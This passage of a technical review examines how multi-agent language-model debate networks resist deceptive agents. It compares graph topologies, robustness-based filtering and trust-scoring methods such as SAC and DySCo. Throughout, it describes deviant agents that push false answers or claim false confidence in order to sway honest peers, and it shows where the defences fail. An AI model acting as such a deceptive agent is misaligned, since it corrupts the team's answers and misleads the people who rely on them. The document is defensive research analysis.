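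*NetSafe* also tested whether standard measures of a graph predict how well it resists attack. One measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for an agent whose neighbours are themselves well connected. The more central the deceptive agent was, the lower the honest agents' accuracy on facts and common-sense questions, with a rank correlation of −0.9 on each. *NetSafe* treats this negative correlation as a failure of the measure, but it would be expected if central agents do more harm. The efficiency of the graph, which rises with density, had correlations of only −0.2 and −0.4.

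Position doesn't explain everything, though. When the researchers moved the deceptive agent from the hub to the outer ring, final accuracy on common-sense questions rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%. The honest hub may have passed on the deceptive agent's claim. In the chain, moving the deceptive agent from the end to the second place raised accuracy by two points, even though two agents could then read its messages directly. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

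The number of deceptive agents mattered more. With one, the complete graph scored about two points higher than the ring on facts and mathematics and three points lower on common sense. With two, the complete graph scored lower on all three tasks: 58.5% against 71.7% on facts, 40.9% against 55.3% on common sense and 73.5% against 79.7% on mathematics. Every honest agent in the complete graph then reads two matching false answers, while in a ring only an honest agent between the two deceptive agents reads both.

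Honest agents in a dense graph can also correct a deviant. *NetSafe* had one agent defend social stereotypes, which the honest agents almost always rejected. In the complete graph, the deviant's own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8%, despite its instructions. In the tree, its accuracy never exceeded 10.9%.

Earlier work on faulty agents had suggested that the arrangement of links matters. In a study first released in 2024, Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams, in which one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, lost the least performance when an agent was faulty. In a similar example in *ResMAS*, a hierarchical graph was more resilient than a centralised one with the same number of agents and links.

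### Hubs in large populations

Simulations of much larger populations show a stronger effect of position. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met in pairs and each chose one of two words, trying to match. They used choice probabilities recorded from four language models, so they could simulate up to 100,000 agents without querying a model at every meeting. In populations of 10,000 that had already agreed on one word, they made some agents always say the other and measured how many of these agents it took to change the whole population's choice.

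In the network with the most uneven distribution of links, the median was 3% of the population when these committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest links. Hubs have more influence because they take part in more meetings. Agents in the best-connected group averaged about 55 links, compared with four or five in the least connected group, so they took part in over twelve times as many meetings.

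When the committed agents were chosen at random, populations in which everyone could meet everyone were usually harder to change. With Phi-4, changing them took 26% to 29% committed agents, depending on which word the population used first, compared with 10% to 13% when every agent had four neighbours. This is probably because sparse networks spread committed agents unevenly. If 15% of a population is committed, about 11% of agents with four neighbours will have at least two committed ones by chance, and the new word can take hold there and spread. The effect depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the population in which everyone could meet everyone was easier to change in one direction.

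Neither word was true or false, so the simulations measure resistance to any persistent minority. A few well-placed agents could overturn either a correct convention or a mistaken one. The agents also had far more chances to change their habits than debaters do.

The effect of a hub on a team therefore depends on which agent occupies it. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let 100 agents choose their own partners while answering questions or debating. Agents that already had many connections tended to attract more, and in some settings the weaker models became central. When stronger models were at the centre, true evidence spread, and making popular agents even more popular improved accuracy. When weaker models were at the centre, the network amplified made-up claims, and making popular agents less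 popular helped. This fits the earlier star experiment by Li, Du and colleagues, where debate did slightly better with the stronger model at the centre.

A designer who knows which agents are reliable could gain from giving them more readers. Without that knowledge, giving every agent the same number of links avoids the risk of a deceptive hub but gives up the benefit of a reliable one.

### The results compared

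| Study | Kind of fault | Task | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NetSafe* | One or two agents defend a false answer | Facts, common sense and mathematics, with a shared question | Mixed with one deceptive agent; the complete graph did worse than the chain and ring with two |
| *MESA* | False messages on one link | Customer service, with separate facts | Safer |
| *MESA* | False messages on one link | Debate, with a shared question | Probably small, since few attacks succeeded |
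| Zhou and colleagues | Agents give random answers | Chess moves | Safer across 30 random graphs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agents give random answers | Mathematics, ten agents | Almost none |
| Hagag and colleagues | Harmful request from a user | Browser, coding and desktop tasks | No consistent direction |
| Passaro and colleagues | Randomly placed agents always say one word | Agreeing on a word | Safer for most models |

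## Can agents filter messages instead of losing links?

Agents can filter messages by keeping enough links for corrections to spread and discarding the messages they find suspect. In the main experiment with deviants, this kept the strongest agents fairly close to their starting accuracy. But an agent that is confident in a wrong answer may discard the correction, so filtering, like cutting links, can block corrections as well as errors. Other methods choose links for each question, which requires guessing which agents are reliable before anyone knows the answer.

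### Dropping extreme values

Engineers who build networks of sensors and robots have long faced a similar problem. Each device holds a number, such as a temperature reading, and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers so that all the devices settle on one value. A single device that never changes its number can pull all the others to that number.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simple defence. The designer picks a number F, the most bad neighbours any honest device is likely to have. At every step, each device drops the highest values above its own, up to F of them, and the lowest values below its own, again up to F. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

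For example, take F = 1 and a device at 20 degrees whose neighbours report 18, 21, 23 and 90. It drops 90 and 18 and moves to 21.3, the average of 20, 21 and 23. Without the filter it would move to 34.4. The filter discards the honest 18 along with the false 90, but it works without identifying which value is false.

Under this rule, the honest devices' values never leave the range in which they started. A bad device can still steer them to any value within that range, so the result may be false.

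### How many links does a filter need?

A device that discards honest values as well as false ones needs enough neighbours to have something useful left. LeBlanc and colleagues measure this with a property called r-robustness. A set of agents S is r-reachable if some agent i in S has at least r neighbours outside it:

|N(i) \ S| ≥ r.

A graph is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets of agents that share no members, at least one set is r-reachable.

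The definition involves two sets because filtering can leave two groups stuck on different values. If every agent drops up to F conflicting messages, a group can change only if one of its members has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that in a sufficiently robust graph, new information always gets into at least one of the two groups.

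A ring of six agents is only 1-robust, so it fails the (F + 1) condition even for a single bad neighbour (F = 1). If the ring is split into two arcs, agents 1 to 3 and agents 4 to 6, the agents at the ends of each arc have one neighbour in the other arc and the middle agents have none, so neither arc is 2-reachable. If one arc holds the value 10 and the other holds 20, then with F = 1 each end agent discards the one conflicting value it reads. No agent ever changes its value, even though none of them is bad.

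A complete graph of n agents is n/2-robust (rounded up), the highest possible value. With six agents, the smaller of two separate sets has at most three members, so each member has at least three neighbours outside it.

Having many links isn't enough alone. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The graph has 20 of the 28 possible links, but with F = 2 every agent discards everything it hears from the other group.

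The arrangement of links matters in small teams too. If six agents have three neighbours each, the team has nine links. When the agents form two triangles joined by three links, each has only one neighbour in the other triangle, so the graph is 1-robust. The graph is 2-robust if the agents are instead split into two trios, with each agent linked to everyone in the other trio and nobody in its own.

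LeBlanc and colleagues study networks where each honest agent has at most F bad neighbours. They prove that the rule can fail if the graph is not (F + 1)-robust and always produces agreement if it is (2F + 1)-robust. An agent with F + 1 neighbours outside its group keeps at least one of their values after dropping F, but that value may come from a bad neighbour. With 2F + 1 such neighbours, it keeps at least F + 1 of their values, and at least one of those must come from an honest neighbour.

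Lee and Panagou (2025) prove in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* that an r-robust graph needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. The smallest team that can be r-robust has 2r − 1 agents. The table applies these results to both conditions.

| F | Smallest team that meets F + 1 | Links it needs | Smallest team that meets 2F + 1 | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 agents | 3 of 3 | 5 agents | 9 of 10 |
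| 2 | 5 agents | 9 of 10 | 9 agents | 30 of 36 |
| 3 | 7 agents | 18 of 21 | 13 agents | 63 of 78 |

In teams this small, filtering requires a nearly complete graph, which gives up most of the savings of sparse debate. Larger teams can keep more of those savings. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that an r-robust graph stays r-robust when a new agent joins with links to any r existing agents. Starting from a triangle, a designer can build a 2-robust team of twenty with 37 links, a density of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a ring.

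Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, point out that no efficient method exists for checking how robust an arbitrary graph is. This is a problem for large networks, but a team of seven has only 966 pairs of sets to check.

### Scoring answers instead of numbers

Dropping the highest and lowest values makes little sense for a debate, because a wrong answer may be close to the right one or may not be a number at all. Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent score the answers it reads. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), works as follows:

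1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each of them. The prompt tells it to solve the problem again, compare the result with the proposed answer and return a number.
3. It picks out the answers that score below its own and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It writes a new answer after reading its current one and the remaining answers with their scores. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that it is correct.

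Suppose F = 2, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. It drops the two lowest and keeps the others. If it had scored its own answer 0.05, it would have dropped nothing, because no neighbour's answer scored lower. Agents therefore filter most when they are confident in their own answers and not at all when they are unsure.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and each round takes two model calls per agent. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 calls, compared with 49 for an ordinary debate with the same number of revisions.

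### Seven agents on three dense graphs

Lee and colleagues tested SAC on teams of four strong agents, two weak ones and one deviant. For 100 competition problems from MATH, the strong agents were GPT-4o-mini and the weak ones GPT-3.5. For 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents were GPT-5 and the weak ones GPT-4o. The researchers set F to 3 to cover the weak agents as well as the deviant.

One test compared SAC with the method of *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), which gives more weight to confident agents. That method can obtain an agent's confidence by asking the agent or by probing the model's hidden states. In this test the agents reported their own confidence, and the deviant always reported 1.0.

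The three graphs were a complete graph, a graph with the fewest links that F = 3 allows, and a random graph that the researchers had checked for the same condition. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the final vote and of the strong and weak agents before and after discussion.

| Questions and graph | Links | Vote, rival | Vote, SAC | Strong agents, rival | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, rival | Weak agents, SAC |
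|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, fewest links | 18 | 35 | 79 | 79 → 48 | 77 → 80 | 25 → 58 | 22 → 26 |
| MATH, random | 18 to 21 | 39 | 79 | 80 → 41 | 81 → 77 | 25 → 42 | 25 → 38 |
| MATH, complete | 21 | 43 | 80 | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 | 23 → 49 | 26 → 34 |
| Commonsense, fewest links | 18 | 27 | 77 | 83 → 39 | 83 → 78 | 77 → 52 | 73 → 77 |
| Commonsense, random | 18 to 21 | 23 | 73 | 83 → 23 | 84 → 78 | 75 → 25 | 73 → 75 |
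| Commonsense, complete | 21 | 17 | 83 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 | 72 → 17 | 77 → 80 |

With the rival method, one agent that overstated its confidence was enough to ruin the team's performance. With SAC, the strong agents ended within six points of where they started. The choice of graph made little difference to SAC's votes. The largest gap was three questions out of 30, on the commonsense questions. SAC also held up when the researchers replaced the weak agents with more deviants. With one, two or three deviants, its vote was right on 80% to 93% of the 30 MATH problems tested.

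But this attack was easy to filter, because the deviant sent a weak model's response to an unrelated question, which an agent can reject without knowing the right answer. The deviant's false confidence could hurt only the rival, since SAC ignores reported confidence. The experiment also had no deviant that argued for its answer, and Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer much more often when it came with plausible reasoning.

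SAC's prompts also warn agents that up to F responses may be malicious or unreliable. Becker and colleagues raised accuracy with a one-sentence warning and no filter, so part of SAC's success may come from the warning. Lee and colleagues didn't test the warning alone.

They also did not report a vote on the first answers, which matters because the four strong agents were already a majority. In one of their experiments, four honest copies of the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol and three deviants answered problems from the mathematics contest HMMT. Each honest agent was right on every problem before the discussion, so a vote at that point would have been right every time. After six rounds, SAC's vote was right 93.3% of the time and the rival's 10%. SAC contained most of the damage, but the team would have done better without any communication.

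All three graphs had at least 86% of the possible links, because F = 3 allows no sparser graph for seven agents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how filtering works in a ring, or whether a team that doesn't meet the (F + 1) condition would fail.

### A high score is not a correct answer

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of SAC on an (F + 1)-robust graph. First, an agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every reliable agent's answer. Second, after each agent drops up to F messages, at least one agent can still reach all the others through the remaining links.

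The first property is weak. Suppose F = 1, and a reliable agent scores its own answer 0.8, a deviant's answer 0.3 and a peer's correct answer 0.2. The agent drops the correct answer and keeps the deviant's, yet the property holds because 0.3 is above 0.2. The property can fail when an agent is mistaken and unsure of itself. If that agent scores its own answer 0.3, the deviant's 0.4 and every reliable peer's 0.9, it drops nothing, because no answer scores below its own. This does less harm, since the reliable peers' answers still have the highest scores.

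The second property holds even if the agent that can reach everyone is the deviant. Lee and colleagues infer from it that the reliable agents stay connected to one another, but their own team is a counterexample. In the complete graph of seven agents, each strong agent reads the three other strong agents, the two weak ones and the deviant. With F = 3, a strong agent could drop the messages from all three of the other strong agents, and only accurate scores prevent this. The (2F + 1) condition of LeBlanc and colleagues would ensure that some honest messages got through, but it requires at least 13 agents when F = 3.

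Accurate scores are hardest to get from the agents that most need correcting. In the ticket-sales example, agent 1 assumed that all tickets cost the same. If agent 1 solves the problem again to score agent 4's answer, it may well repeat the assumption and give the right answer a low score. It might notice the mistake if agent 4 explained it, but the mathematics prompt in SAC instructs agents to give revised answers as a bare number.

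The results for weak agents fit this concern. On MATH, GPT-3.5 agents in the graph with the fewest links improved by only four points, although each had at least two strong neighbours that were right about 80% of the time. Under the rival method, weak agents improved by 33 points, but strong agents fell by 31 as the whole team moved towards the same answers. The accuracy figures don't show whether SAC's weak agents discarded the corrections or read them and kept their own answers.

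Small Qwen models did better with SAC, which raised the weak agents' accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 13 to 17 points and the strong agents' by three or four. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well agents can judge answers, and that an overconfident agent can reject correct neighbours and keep its wrong answer.

An agent can discard at most F messages, so if more than F neighbours send it the right answer, at least one copy gets through. With F = 3, for example, an agent can discard the right answer even when three neighbours send it. A smaller F protects corrections better but lets more false claims through when there are several deviants.

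The earlier example with invented flip rates shows how selective a filter has to be. There, the flip rates for errors and corrections were both half as high in the chain as in the complete graph. The table shows the net change in correct answers per 1,000 questions if a filter lowers these rates in the complete graph.

| Team | No filter | Filter halves both rates | Filter cuts error flips by 60% and correction flips by 30% |
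|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team, often with a deviant | −64 | −32 | −21 |
| Weaker team, often with an informed agent | +70 | +35 | +52 |
| Team that often has either | +8 | +4 | +18 |

A filter that blocks half of both has the same effect as the chain but takes more computation, because agents still have to read and score every message. The more selective filter beats the chain for all three teams. But the weaker team would still do best with no filter, because it has few right answers to protect.

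Lee and colleagues don't report how many right and wrong answers their agents discarded, so it's unclear how well SAC separates the two. Agents that simply read each other's messages aren't very selective. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, they adopted corrections only slightly more often than false claims. Agents may be more selective if they solve the problem again before scoring an answer. With the detector on selected links in *MESA*, blocking more errors likewise meant blocking more honest messages.

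### Choosing links by role

A program can also decide before the discussion who should hear whom. Shen and colleagues built EIB-Learner to give accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. It designs a new graph for each question:

1. A text encoder turns each agent's role and prompt, together with the question, into a list of numbers.
2. Two small neural networks process these numbers. One passes them along a chain, to imitate how sparse graphs limit errors, and the other passes them through a complete graph, to imitate how dense graphs spread corrections.
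3. Each network gives every pair of agents a value between 0 and 1.
4. A third network reads the question and decides how much weight each set of values gets. The combined values are the probabilities with which the program draws the links.

Shen and colleagues trained the system on 40 or 60 questions with known answers, rewarding it when the team's final answer was right. With GPT-4o agents, it averaged 91.4% on the six benchmarks described earlier, compared with 90.0% for the best competing method, G-Designer, and 87.5% for ordinary debate. On MMLU, it answered three more of the 153 questions correctly than G-Designer did.

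With nine GPT-3.5 agents, EIB-Learner cost $17.02 to run on 1,000 MMLU questions, compared with $31.67 for a complete graph and $15.38 for a chain. It was more accurate than both.

Removing the network based on the complete graph lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.6 points, and removing the one based on the chain lowered it by 1.8. This might mean that blocked corrections hurt these teams more than the spread of errors did. But the researchers measured only accuracy, so the networks may have helped for other reasons.

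In a test with a hostile prompt inserted into one agent, accuracy fell by 1.24 points with EIB-Learner and by up to 11.8 points with simple graphs such as the chain and the tree. The chain's poor result is surprising because Shen and colleagues had found that it passed on fewer forced errors than any denser graph. The kind of attack or the way the team combines its answers may explain the difference.

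EIB-Learner uses an agent's role description to estimate its reliability, and it sets the links before any agent has answered. It can learn to give a mathematical analyst more links on a word problem, but if someone tampers with that agent without changing the text that the encoder reads, the agent keeps those extra links. The small loss under attack may therefore come from the shape of the graphs, or from the separate agent that summarises the discussion and gives the final answer, rather than from detecting the deviant agent.

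The approach also helps little in an ordinary debate. If all agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, their descriptions are identical, so the program cannot use them to choose between agents.

### Choosing links by estimated trust

DySCo, the method in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, uses what agents write during the debate. In every round, it scores the link from each possible sender j to each reader i:

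s(i, j) = αT(j) + βc(j) + γD(i, j) + δH(i, j) − ηL(j).

T is trust in the sender, c its reported confidence, D how much its answer differs from the reader's, H how relevant its role is to the task, and L the resources needed to read its message. Each reader receives messages from the k highest-scoring senders. A sender writes a short critique of the reader's answer instead of passing on its full reasoning. The final vote weights each answer by trust in its author and the author's confidence.

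The experiments used six GPT-3.5 agents on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, for up to three rounds. In the sparse methods, each agent read messages from two peers. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | LogiQA | StrategyQA | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on six independent answers | 78.5 | 72.4 | 80.2 | 2,500 |
| Complete graph | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 14,500 |
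| Ring | 80.1 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 4,200 |
| Two random peers | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 4,200 |
| Two peers chosen by trust alone | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 4,400 |

DySCo was two points more accurate than the complete graph on average and used 69% fewer tokens. Part of the saving comes from compressing messages. Without compression, DySCo would use about 8,200 tokens per question on GSM8K instead of 4,500, and its accuracy would be 0.2 points higher.

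Its lead of almost four points over two random peers conflicts with the finding by Wang and colleagues that random peers were as good as more elaborate choices. A likely reason is that DySCo has an extra source of information. It updates an agent's trust by

new T = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A),

where V is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and A is its agreement with the current majority. The verifier can be an outside tool, such as a program that checks calculations or runs code, or another language model acting as a judge. The paper doesn't specify which one the experiments used. If a verifier could reliably recognise right answers, the team could use it to pick its final answer directly. If it can't, DySCo has the same weakness as SAC, except that one judge's mistake affects every reader.

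Agreement with the majority is a poor sign of reliability when the majority is wrong. Suppose five agents share a mistake, the sixth is right, and the verifier's score V and the agreement score A count equally. A perfect verifier gives the sixth agent V = 1 and the others V = 0, but the agreement scores are the reverse, so all six end up with the same trust and the wrong answer is likely to win the vote.

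Trust also has little time to build up. Every agent starts each question with the same trust, 1/n, so trust can't be used to distinguish a deviant from anyone else in the first exchange. The choice then depends on the other terms, some of which favour a deviant. The paper's default weights are 0.20 for confidence, 0.25 for disagreement and 0.30 for trust. If two peers both disagree with a reader and differ only in that the honest one reports a confidence of 0.7 and the deviant reports 1.0, the deviant's link scores 0.06 higher. For the honest peer's link to score higher, the deviant's trust would have to be more than 0.2 below the honest peer's.

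The preference for disagreement is useful in an honest team because a peer with a different answer may have a correction. But when an agent is already right, the preference leads it to read a peer that is wrong. The paper didn't test DySCo with a deviant agent, but Lee and colleagues' experiment shows how much damage one false report of confidence can do to a method that relies on reported confidence.

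The paper warns that overconfident agents could mislead the system, and that early trust could concentrate attention on a few agents and hide minority views. It suggests adding occasional random links so that agents with low trust are still heard.
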